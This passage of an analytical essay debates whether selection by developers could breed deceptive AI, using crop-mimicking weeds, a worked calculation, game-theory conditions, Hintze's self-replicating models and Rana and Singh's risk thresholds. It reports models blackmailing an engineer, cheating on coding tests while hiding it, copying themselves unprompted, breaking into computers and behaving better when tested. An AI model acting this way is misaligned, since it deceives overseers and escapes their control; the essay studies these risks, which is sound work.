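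The sharpest disagreement is about whether present models deceive. Müller and colleagues say models already show skill at deception, and that hidden triggers for bad behaviour can survive ordinary safety training. Boudry thinks most apparent deception is storytelling, because models learn from text by people who lie and scheme, and a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would do. He adds that deception currently reduces a model's chances of being copied, because companies retrain models that deceive.

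Boudry's explanation fits the fictional test in which a model threatened an engineer with blackmail, but not the OpenAI model that learned to cheat on programming tests, because no story called for cheating. That model kept cheating after training had removed the plans to cheat from its reasoning, so retraining can remove the evidence of a behaviour without stopping it.

Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. This is true and matters for preventing harm, but it does not support the biological argument that selection produces deception in populations that lacked it.

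Finally, they differ over how soon AI might begin to evolve without control. Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a coding agent and the system keeps the successful versions. Boudry notes that people chose the coding tests that define success. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this behavior is not yet a result of evolution. They also argue, citing the precautionary principle, that governments should act before the evidence is certain when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. This argument supports taking precautions, but it isn't evidence that collapse is likely.

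### What weeds show about selection by people

Barnyard grass that resembles rice is a useful test of both positions, because the farmers whose weeding favoured the resemblance had foresight and wanted the opposite result. If Boudry and Friederich think deliberate selection is enough to prevent deception, they are wrong. The outcome depends on the trait that the selectors can see, which may differ from the one they care about.

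The weed also supports part of Boudry and Friederich's argument. It was not domesticated by their definition, because farmers never controlled its reproduction. Any plant they missed dropped its own seed. The rice beside it was domesticated, and it became more useful to people.

Controlling reproduction does not always prevent deception. In some varieties of gold-of-pleasure, a weed of flax fields, the seeds came to behave like flax seeds when farmers winnowed the harvest, separating it with a current of air. Farmers chose which seeds to sow but could not tell what they were choosing, so they kept both kinds and sowed them together. Likewise, a developer who decides which AI systems to copy can still copy deceptive ones.

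A calculation with invented numbers shows how this might happen. Suppose that out of 1,000 AI variants, 900 are honest, 99 deceive crudely and one deceives subtly. Developers discard 90 per cent of the crude deceivers and 20 per cent of the subtle ones. The deceivers that escape notice look more capable than they are, so developers copy them 1.5 times as often as honest variants. In each generation, the ratio of crude deceivers to honest variants falls to 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 times its previous value. The ratio of subtle deceivers to honest variants rises to 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times its previous value.

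| Generation | Deceptive share of all variants |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 4% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 38 | 53% |

In the example, deception almost disappears at first because nearly all of it is crude. Boudry cites a report that newer models score better on tests of alignment (how well their behaviour fits what people want) and calls this domestication working as advertised. The early generations in the example would show the same improvement.

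But the outcome in this example requires the catch rates to stay the same for dozens of generations and the subtle deceivers to keep their advantage. If developers learned to catch more than a third of the subtle deceivers, these would leave fewer copies than honest variants and would decline too. The farmers' weeding is a reason to keep improving the tests, especially by looking for deception that the current tests miss, but it doesn't show that developers must fail.

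### Whether the conditions for deception hold for AI

The game theory of false signals applies to AI only where its conditions hold, and that depends on who receives the signal. During training, the receiver is the person or program that scores a model's answers. In a market, it is the customer. If an AI system copies itself without permission, the receiver is anyone who might notice and stop it.

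| Condition | Training | Market competition | Uncontrolled copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender gains from a response that a well-informed receiver would withhold | On some tasks | For some products | Almost always |
| Receivers cannot easily detect falsehood | On some tasks | Often | Uncertain |
| Receivers gain on average by responding | Yes | Yes, while most output is useful | Only if the system imitates something they trust |
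| Senders can inherit or learn the deception | Yes | Yes | In doubt |

In training, a model "gains" when a high score makes the same kind of answer more common. It has a conflict of interest with the developer only where a false answer can score better than the best true one. This can't happen on an arithmetic problem with a known solution, but it can on a long research summary if the person scoring it judges mainly by how thorough it sounds. The evaluator can't respond to deception by ignoring every answer, as a bird might ignore a butterfly's colours, because training consists of acting on the scores. All four conditions therefore hold for work that is difficult to check, but not for work that is easy to check.

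Customers have more freedom to stop responding. Suppose an accurate report from an AI system saves a company one hour, and a false one causes nine hours of repairs. The company should stop relying on the reports once more than 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent, are false. Customers can also return, compare suppliers and publish complaints. The client in the bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues could do none of this. Markets should favour deception most where a customer buys once, or where even an experienced customer cannot tell afterwards whether the product worked. Successful habits can spread between companies because developers imitate their rivals' products and methods.

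An AI system that copied itself without permission would have an obvious conflict of interest with the people who would shut it down. People have no reason to trust an unknown program, but it could exploit their existing trust by imitating a colleague's message or a routine software update. This would be perceptual exploitation, as when an orchid attracts male bees by imitating a female. A large model would be harder to hide than a computer virus because running it takes a lot of computing power. The least certain condition is whether the system's copies would differ in ways that later copies inherit.

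### Whether self-copying language models can evolve

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested this with very small language models. Copying a model's file produces an exact duplicate, so a population of such copies has no variation and cannot evolve. Hintze therefore gave each model a "genome", a string of text that was also a computer program. The model wrote out the string, and running that output created a new model and trained it to write the same string. Writing mistakes acted as mutations, and later generations inherited some of them.

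Selection then improved the models. Hintze began with a model that copied itself exactly only 5.5 per cent of the time. A population of 100 competed for a fixed amount of computing, and after 16 generations the figure had risen to 92 per cent. In a separate lineage, selection on a simple task, catching falling blocks, produced a perfect solution in 107 steps. Parts of the genome that did not affect success, such as a story that the models copied but never used, gradually accumulated errors.

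In a different method, closer to how a large model might copy itself, each model produced a program that copied its weights and changed a few of them at random. These populations improved only slightly on the block task, from 50 per cent correct to between 57 and 60 per cent on average. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, and 12 survived by disabling the line of code that caused mutations. Most mutations were harmful, so selection favoured models that had none, but those models could not adapt any further.

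Hintze also had a real language model with 0.6 billion parameters generate text to train a "child" model. On standard tests, the child kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Making 100 better copies would take an estimated four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Hintze concludes that evolving large models this way is infeasible for now, but warns that someone could cheaply evolve tiny ones for a narrow purpose such as exploiting a security weakness.

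These experiments show that language models can have heritable variation, a premise of the evolutionary argument, and that copying alone does not provide it. None of them measured deception, nor did they test an easier route to heritable variation. Two AI agents with identical weights can have different instructions, notes and tools, and each can pass these on when it copies itself. The agents in the experiment by Ying and colleagues changed their behaviour by rewriting only their instructions. If copies inherited such changes, a population could evolve without mutations in the weights.

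### How AI systems differ from organisms

Developers have a kind of access to a model that no receiver in nature has to a sender. A warbler, for example, cannot read or edit a cuckoo's genes. Developers can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail of its situation, examine its internal activity, retrain it or go back to an earlier version. They can therefore disrupt the conditions for deception in ways that animals cannot.

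The access has limits. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, much as breeders judge animals, and that this can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose that a model does something disastrous once in a million uses. The chance that 100,000 tests reveal nothing is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.90

The model would probably pass, and then fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. A model that behaved better whenever it recognised a test would be even harder to catch.

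Boudry and Friederich accept that developers do not fully understand their models, but argue that this does not make selection blind. They point out that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA, though some of their potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. But deception requires only that the selector miss a difference, even if selection isn't blind. Although tools for inspecting a model's internals reduce this problem, they can recreate it if developers also use them to decide which models to keep, because those models will include any deceptive ones that the tools miss. Developers can limit this by reserving some tools for checking and never training or selecting models to pass them.

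Another difference is that language models learn deception from human text. An orchid lineage needed many generations of selection to evolve a flower that mimics a female insect, but a language model can learn to write a convincing lie even if lying never gave it an advantage. The biological record is therefore a poor guide to how soon deception appears in AI. A language model's lie also does not count as another independent origin of deception, because the model learned it from a species that already lied. Ofria's digital organisms are a better candidate for a new origin, because their ancestors did not mislead the test and they had nobody to copy.

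*Instrumental succession* argues that it is a mistake to assume AI will behave like a living thing, because natural selection shaped the goals of every animal with a brain around reproduction, whereas people engineered AI systems for other purposes. This counts against expecting AI systems to want to survive or dominate merely because animals do. It counts less against expecting functional deception, because that occurs even in plants, which have no wants.

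### Proposed thresholds for evolvable AI

If the danger increases as people lose control of copying, someone needs to be able to tell when that is happening. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, welcome the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios but say that regulators cannot enforce it without measurable criteria. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system together with the tools and services around it:

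- whether it can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether memories, instructions, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
- whether it can produce new variants, for example by rewriting itself or merging with other models;
- whether rewards, users, markets or the need to avoid detection favour some variants over others;
- whether it has access to outside resources such as the internet, cloud computing or robots.

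They would forbid AI systems to obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require that people be able to identify and revoke every variant. They would also require developers to test in advance that they can shut a system down. They think deception matters more if deceptive variants can persist, combine with others and undergo selection.

Most of these proposals are prohibitions or items on a checklist, and Rana and Singh do not say how much persistence or variation would be too much. Their proposal for lineage records is more useful for settling the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics. Developers would record which instructions, memories and modifications each system inherited from earlier ones. If they also tested each version for deception and counted how often people copied it, they could estimate the covariance in the Price equation and find out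 whether deceptive variants were copied more often.
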